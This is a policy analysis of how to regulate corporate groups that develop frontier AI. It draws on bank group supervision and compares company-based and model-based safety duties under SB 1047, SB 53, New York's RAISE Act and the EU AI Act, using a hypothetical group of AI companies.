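| Tool for banks | Version for an AI group | Closest rule in current AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised parent | ParentCo answers for every company's compliance with one framework | None; New York's disclosure statement can name a parent as an owner |
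| Capital measured across the group | A register of the group's models, computing power and copies of weights | EU providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk; New York registers large developers |
| Limits on dealings with affiliates | Conditions for passing on weights, and limits on outputs used for distillation | None specific to affiliates |
| Duty to support the bank | ParentCo pays for LabCo's testing and security | None |
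| Reporting and colleges | Incident reports covering the whole group, which authorities share | Developers report incidents; affiliates need not report to them |

Making the parent accountable would close the largest gap in the LabCo example, because ParentCo can overrule every company in the group but has no duties under the state laws unless it helped train the model. A supervisor could require ParentCo to adopt one framework for the whole group and name an executive responsible for it. The supervisor could also inspect ParentCo's records, which would make it easier to find out who ordered a launch.

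A group register would list each model, the model it came from, the computing power used to train it, its test results and every company that holds its weights. It would show that BoughtCo had trained its small model on LabCo's outputs, which officials might not otherwise know. Under the EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of such models. But BoughtCo's model falls below that threshold, and each provider reports only its own models.

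The bank limits need more adjustment. A bank that lends 10% of its capital to an affiliate can lose only that 10%, whereas one copy of the weights gives ProductCo LabCo's entire model. A rule for weights would therefore have to set conditions for sharing them. Before receiving a copy, ProductCo could have to match LabCo's security and agree to follow its framework and return modified versions for testing. A version of the exemption for sister banks could let LabCo share weights with less paperwork when a supervisor already held the affiliate to the same standard.

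A numerical limit makes more sense for distillation, which usually depends on collecting many outputs, as in DeepSeek's experiment. LabCo could limit how many outputs BoughtCo collects without a safety review. The limit could include outputs that a contractor collects on BoughtCo's behalf, just as American law counts loans that reach an affiliate through an outsider. The limit would be hard to set, because a few thousand well-chosen examples might be enough to transfer one dangerous skill.

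The duty of support matters because a lab may depend on its parent for money. At the chip prices assumed earlier, LabCo's training run cost more than twice its yearly revenue. If ParentCo cut LabCo's funding, LabCo might have to lay off its safety testers while it still had a dangerous model to protect. A supervisor could require ParentCo to keep paying for testing and security as long as anyone in the group held the model's weights.

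Incident reporting is the easiest tool to extend, because part of it already exists. Frontier developers will have to report incidents to New York within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But ProductCo has no duty under the Act to pass on what it learns from customers. A group rule could start the reporting deadline when any company in the group discovers an incident. Morrison Foerster points out that New York must also accept reports from members of the public, so an engineer at ProductCo could report an incident directly.

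New York, California, Illinois and the EU could each receive different information about the same group, much as BCCI's regulators did. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could then share information as members of a supervisory college do, although no state would be responsible for the whole group.

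### An AI office inside a financial regulator

New York has placed its frontier AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) reports to the department's superintendent and can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. By November 2026, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers and the state's Attorney General had announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

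New York created the department in 2011 by combining its banking and insurance regulators. The banking regulator had seized BCCI's New York office in 1991, and the insurance regulator had supervised some of AIG's insurers, so DIGIT can ask colleagues how a group hides risk in an affiliate. DIGIT will also get technical help from a new state research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems and help review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

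But the office's location does not give it a bank supervisor's powers. The RAISE Act directs DIGIT to collect filings from developers but does not make their parent companies subject to supervision. DIGIT might use its rulemaking power to ask for more information about affiliates, but a developer could object that such a rule went beyond carrying out the Act.

### Where the comparison breaks down

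A bank supervisor's strongest power comes from licensing. Bingham concluded that if the Bank of England could not find out how a group did its business, it was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". Most AI developers do not need a licence, so a regulator usually cannot demand a simpler corporate structure as a condition of operating. New York's disclosure statement is the closest equivalent, but developers do not have to use it to show that officials can supervise their group.

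Supervisors can also add up capital across a banking group, but they cannot add up the risk of AI models in the same way. LabCo, ProductCo and BoughtCo together used 3.24×10^26 operations in training, nearly all of them LabCo's. BoughtCo's model could still be the most dangerous if it did not refuse harmful requests as LabCo's models do. Ten more copies of a harmless chatbot would add very little risk, while connecting one approved model to a laboratory's ordering system could add a lot. A group register would help a supervisor decide what to inspect, but not calculate a single figure for the group's total risk.

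Bank records are also easier to check. When a bank lends to an affiliate, the loan should appear as an asset in the bank's accounts and a debt in the affiliate's, so an examiner can compare the two. Copying a file of weights creates no such pair of entries, so the register would depend on access logs, which a determined employee might get around.

Banks also have public guarantees, and AI labs have nothing comparable. Governments insure deposits, and central banks lend to banks in an emergency, so taxpayers have a direct interest in how a bank uses its money. According to the Federal Reserve, the affiliate limits exist partly to stop a bank from passing this subsidy to the rest of its group. That reason doesn't apply to AI labs, which weakens the case for copying the limits exactly. There is still a case for supervision, because people outside the group would suffer much of the harm from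 a catastrophe.

BCCI may also be a misleading precedent. Its founder designed its structure to evade regulation, according to *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the Senate report. AI groups usually have ordinary reasons for owning many companies, such as taxes and acquisitions, which is a good reason to begin with disclosure rather than a ban on complicated structures. Disclosure would have done little to stop BCCI, which lied about the banks it owned, but most AI groups are listed companies or sell to large customers, so they have more to lose from lying.

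### Proposals to borrow from finance

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by GovAI, Wills argues that supervision may be the best way to manage the risks of frontier AI while allowing innovation. He uses "supervision" to mean giving regulatory staff the power to gather information and considerable discretion over how to respond. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he acknowledges that supervisors can have real power with little accountability, but argues that they often use it effectively.

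*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong post, builds on his work. It considers finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though nuclear accidents look more like an AI catastrophe. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. AIG's choice of supervisor suggests that group supervision could make capture worse if companies can influence which agency supervises them.

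*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) focuses on how similar risks could build up at several labs at once. For AI that labs use internally, it proposes buffers, stress tests and a coordinated way to respond to warnings, modelled on the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Similar risks could also build up within a group, since a technique that defeats LabCo's safeguards might also work on ProductCo's version. For that reason alone, a supervisor should know which models are related, even without a way to add up their risks.

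US officials have also considered an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under government supervision. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* argues that such a body could require every lab to have experts attack its models before release, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. An article in Lawfare argues that designing the body's governance carefully can limit the risks of capture and excessive regulation.

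CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more cautious. It compares industry funding to companies paying agencies to rate their own bonds before 2008. It also points out that a body with access to every lab's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies. A group register of where every copy of a model's weights is stored would carry a smaller version of that risk, so the supervisor would need security at least as good as the lab's.

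The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the power such a body would have over competition. If the law made membership a condition of releasing frontier models, expelling a lab could keep its products off the market. The objection is strongest if rival labs help decide on expulsions, and weaker if a public authority decides and a court can review the decision.

These proposals mostly concern which developers to supervise and who should do it. So does *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues for regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. A new body could still leave ParentCo out. FINRA's members are brokerage firms, not their parent companies, and an AI body built the same way would have authority over LabCo but not over ParentCo, which can overrule LabCo.

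## Attaching safety duties to models instead of companies

Frontier AI laws are typically based on the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would base them on the company that develops it. A company-based duty covers everything a qualifying firm does, including training, internal use and the protection of its research. A model-based duty covers a particular model and applies to whoever holds, changes or sells it. In the LabCo example, ProductCo's launch falls outside a company-based law if ProductCo is too small to qualify, and outside a model-based law if ProductCo's version no longer counts as the model that LabCo trained.

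### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks at a frontier lab are not properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage the lab's safety systems. A lab might also quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things. Rules about how a developer handles its models would not cover these risks.

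Models can also be riskier together than apart. For example, a lab might have a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A law that covered only the stronger model could fail to address the danger of connecting them.

For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer resembles a bank more than a drug company. A drugmaker's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

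Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, so officials would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A spending test also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which they would have if a law applied only to models known to have them.

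The obvious way around a spending test is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools to deal with this, including veil piercing and the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Veil piercing is poorly suited to this because it usually requires some abuse of the corporate form, and most groups have innocent reasons for owning several companies. A common-control test is better, and a legislature could apply one by adding up the spending of all affiliates, as California already does with revenue.

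They admit they have no good answer for dangerous models from smaller firms. At the chip prices assumed earlier, LabCo's training run cost about $420 million. The sample test would not cover LabCo unless it spent another $580 million on AI development that year, even though its model is well past California's threshold.

### The case for regulating the model

Supporters of model-based rules point out that anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, whatever company they work for. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, argue that the unique challenges of frontier models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably) or their users". They were commenting on an early version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.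 That report compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of a model, its test results and its impact, such as how many commercial users it has.

The final report cautioned against developer-level thresholds such as the number of employees, which "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). It described training computation as potentially the most attractive option. A spending test may miss fewer key players than a headcount, because a small team can spend a great deal on chips. But it could still miss a company like BoughtCo, which made a capable model for about $5.6 million.

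Training computation is also fairly easy to observe. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from its training inputs. That prediction has become less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models do better when they use more computation per answer. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that increasing this computation by 100 to 1,000 times can typically make up for a hundredfold cut in training computation.

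Arnold and Bernardo reply that a model with more training still tends to perform better for the same amount of computation per answer. They would use training computation as a first filter and then test what the model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that does not govern what happens after training.

A model-based law could also decide which models to cover by performance alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. BoughtCo's small model would qualify if it had learned most of LabCo's abilities, but not if it were good only at biology. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message for SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

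### SB 1047's rule for derivatives

SB 1047 is the most detailed American attempt so far to attach responsibility to a model. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer.

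The bill classed copies with less fine-tuning than that as "covered model derivatives", along with unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

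Under SB 1047, ProductCo's fine-tune, which used 2×10^25 operations and would have cost about $28 million, would have counted as a derivative of LabCo's model. LabCo would therefore have had to consider its risks, while ProductCo would have had no duties. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, only developers and operators of large computing clusters had obligations, apart from a ban on contractors retaliating against whistleblowers. The bill therefore set its scope by model but always held a developer responsible.

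Defenders considered this division fair. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi describes the original developer as responsible for cheap fine-tunes and the fine-tuner as responsible for expensive ones. As with the EU's one-third rule, the argument is that the original developer can foresee small changes. Someone who spends tens of millions of dollars fine-tuning a model can also afford to test it.

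Read literally, however, the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove a model's refusals would not have been a covered model, and it would have been a derivative only if someone also combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of later modifications. A court might have corrected it.

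The drafters also changed the threshold at which responsibility passes to the fine-tuner. An earlier version of the bill, quoted by thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set it at 25% of the original training computation. For LabCo's model that is 7.5×10^25 operations, two and a half times the final limit. A fine-tune using 5×10^25 operations would have been LabCo's responsibility under the earlier version but the fine-tuner's under the final bill.

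Pistillo and Villalobos found another gap in SB 1047, which counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model just below the threshold and then fine-tuned it past 10^26 operations without the model being covered. SB 53 closed that gap by adding training and fine-tuning compute together when the same developer does both.

Neither law covers BoughtCo's distilled model, which is not a copy of LabCo's and used too little computation to qualify on its own. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold saving in computation when a developer reuses an existing model. BoughtCo's 4×10^24 operations would then count as up to 4×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but still below California's. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that similar models could share paperwork, but that rules meant to prevent a particular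 harm may have to cover derivatives and distilled models to be effective.

The strongest objection to the derivatives rule was that a developer cannot recall published weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. thezvi points out that the bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled. But the developer still had to take reasonable care before publishing, and for a very dangerous model that might have meant not publishing it. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the rule, while people who value open models could reasonably see it as a serious drawback.

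SB 1047 also tied its penalties to the model. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. LabCo's maximum would have been about $42 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A group could not have lowered its SB 1047 maximum by keeping little revenue in its lab.

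### Licences, resale contracts and safety records

Companies can attach duties to a model without legislation. A developer that shares weights can require each recipient to accept conditions and to impose them on anyone who gets a copy later. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, requires anyone who passes on the model to include the same use restrictions in their own agreement. Its definition of a derivative includes a model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. If LabCo adopted that definition and added a duty to test for biological risk, its licence could cover both ProductCo's fine-tune and BoughtCo's distilled model.

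A licence can also treat a corporate group as a single entity. Meta's licences for its Llama models require a company to request separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. A similar clause could apply LabCo's testing conditions to every affiliate of a licensee.

The developer can sue a recipient who breaks the safety duties in a model's licence agreement, but someone who later gets the model from that recipient may never have agreed to them. Copyright could help, because a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. It is uncertain whether this would work for model weights, because American copyright requires a human author and a computer produces the weights through training. The duties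 can also disappear if a thief publishes the weights, or if the developer chooses a licence without them, as DeepSeek did when it released R1 under the MIT licence.

ParentCo controls both LabCo and ProductCo, so it can tell LabCo not to sue or have the two companies rewrite the licence. LabCo could guard against this by giving an outsider, such as an independent auditor, the right to enforce the testing condition and to veto changes to it. English law has allowed contracts to give third parties enforceable rights since 1999, and American courts recognise such rights if the parties clearly intended them. ParentCo would have to agree to this protection, since it could refuse to let LabCo sign.

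Contracts work better when a company sells access to another developer's model without handing over the weights. Amazon and Google, for example, sell Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, and customers must accept Anthropic's rules on use. If a customer breaks those rules, the seller can close the account without going to court. The developer can also refuse to supply new models to a seller that ignores violations. The developer loses this leverage when the contract ends, and has less of it if it relies on the seller for revenue or computing power.

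A company can also use a contract to escape a duty. SB 1047 would have voided any term that made someone take on another person's liability under the bill in return for access to a model. LabCo could have required ProductCo to run tests, but it could not have made ProductCo pay LabCo's penalties as a condition of getting the weights.

A safety record could also accompany the weights. LabCo would list the tests it ran, the results, the safeguards it assumed and any tools it left out of the tests. It could then compute a fingerprint of the weight files and sign the record cryptographically. If ProductCo fine-tuned the model, the fingerprint would no longer match, and ProductCo would need a new record that named LabCo's model as the source and described ProductCo's changes.

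A record like this obliges anyone to test only if a law, a licence or a customer requires a valid record before deployment. A cloud company or a site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host a frontier model without one, and the FTC could act against a seller that misled customers with a false record. But anyone can delete the record and keep the weights. Distillation avoids the record altogether, because BoughtCo never receives LabCo's files.

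### Four test cases

The table compares a simple version of each design with the two California texts. The company-based duty applies separately to each company that spends enough, and the model-based duty applies to anyone who holds a covered model.

| Case | Company-based duty | Model-based duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabCo gives ProductCo its weights | Covers the handover, but ProductCo's launch only if ProductCo qualifies | Covers both | LabCo answers for both | LabCo has duties; ProductCo has none |
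| Researchers leave LabCo without weights | Covers the new employer once it spends or plans to spend enough | No duty until the new employer has a covered model | Duties begin before it trains a covered model | Duties begin when it starts training a frontier model |
| A small outside firm does a $1,000 fine-tune | Missed | Covered if the definition includes small changes | LabCo answers, on the defenders' reading | No duty on the firm |
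| ParentCo's group trains ten models just below the threshold | Covered if one company spends enough | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Adding up the group's spending would fix the company-based rule's problem with ProductCo and help with the ten models. At the earlier chip prices, training each model with 9×10^25 operations would cost about $125 million, so all ten would cost $1.25 billion. One company that trained them all in a single year would pass the $1 billion test, but ten subsidiaries that trained one each would pass it only if their spending were combined. The models may be more dangerous together, because developers increasingly have many models work on parts of the same task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens of small models running together are safer than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

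Both designs have difficulty with departing staff because neither attaches duties to people. If LabCo's researchers join a firm as large as Microsoft, as most of Inflection's did, a company-based rule covers their work immediately. At a start-up, they might work for a year before any duty applied. LabCo could sue if they took trade secrets, but trade-secret law does not require the new employer to test anything. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. A rule that applied to researchers personally would take away much of their freedom, so it is probably better to accept this gap and start duties when a new training run begins.

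A company-based rule handles the cheap fine-tune well only if a covered company does the fine-tuning. That company must then manage the risk whether or not anyone calls the result a new model. A model-based rule can also cover a small outside firm, but a firm that spends $1,000 on fine-tuning can't afford a full biological-risk assessment. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiered requirements for such cases. The firm might only have to run a short automated check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

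### Laws that combine the two tests

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to a developer that meets both its model test and its revenue test. This spares small firms and routine models, but it also exempts any developer that either test wrongly leaves out. ParentCo, for example, would avoid these duties despite its $50 billion in revenue if every model in the group fell just below 10^26 operations.

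The legislature made that choice deliberately. According to a California Assembly analysis, one amendment to the bill excluded models below the compute threshold. Another replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

A law could instead apply to any developer that meets either test. It would then cover both a lab with one dangerous model and a large company with many smaller ones, but it would also cover more firms, including some whose models pose little risk.

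Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise in which a developer that trains even one frontier model becomes responsible for all its risky activities, including those that involve smaller models. They prefer a spending test but think this could be a sensible intermediate step. The compromise would still miss ProductCo and BoughtCo if it applied only to LabCo. If it applied to the whole group, one company's training of a frontier model would be enough to cover the sister company's launch, the distilled model and any number of models below the threshold.

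Group-wide coverage would not help once the weights left the group, so the law would also need a duty that attaches to the model and binds outside recipients. The law could require the original developer to share weights only under a licence with testing conditions, and let a regulator enforce those conditions directly. ParentCo could not then waive them, and later recipients could not avoid them by saying they had never signed the licence. Published weights would remain the hardest case, because a regulator can act against a company that sells a modified model but may never find a person who runs one at home.
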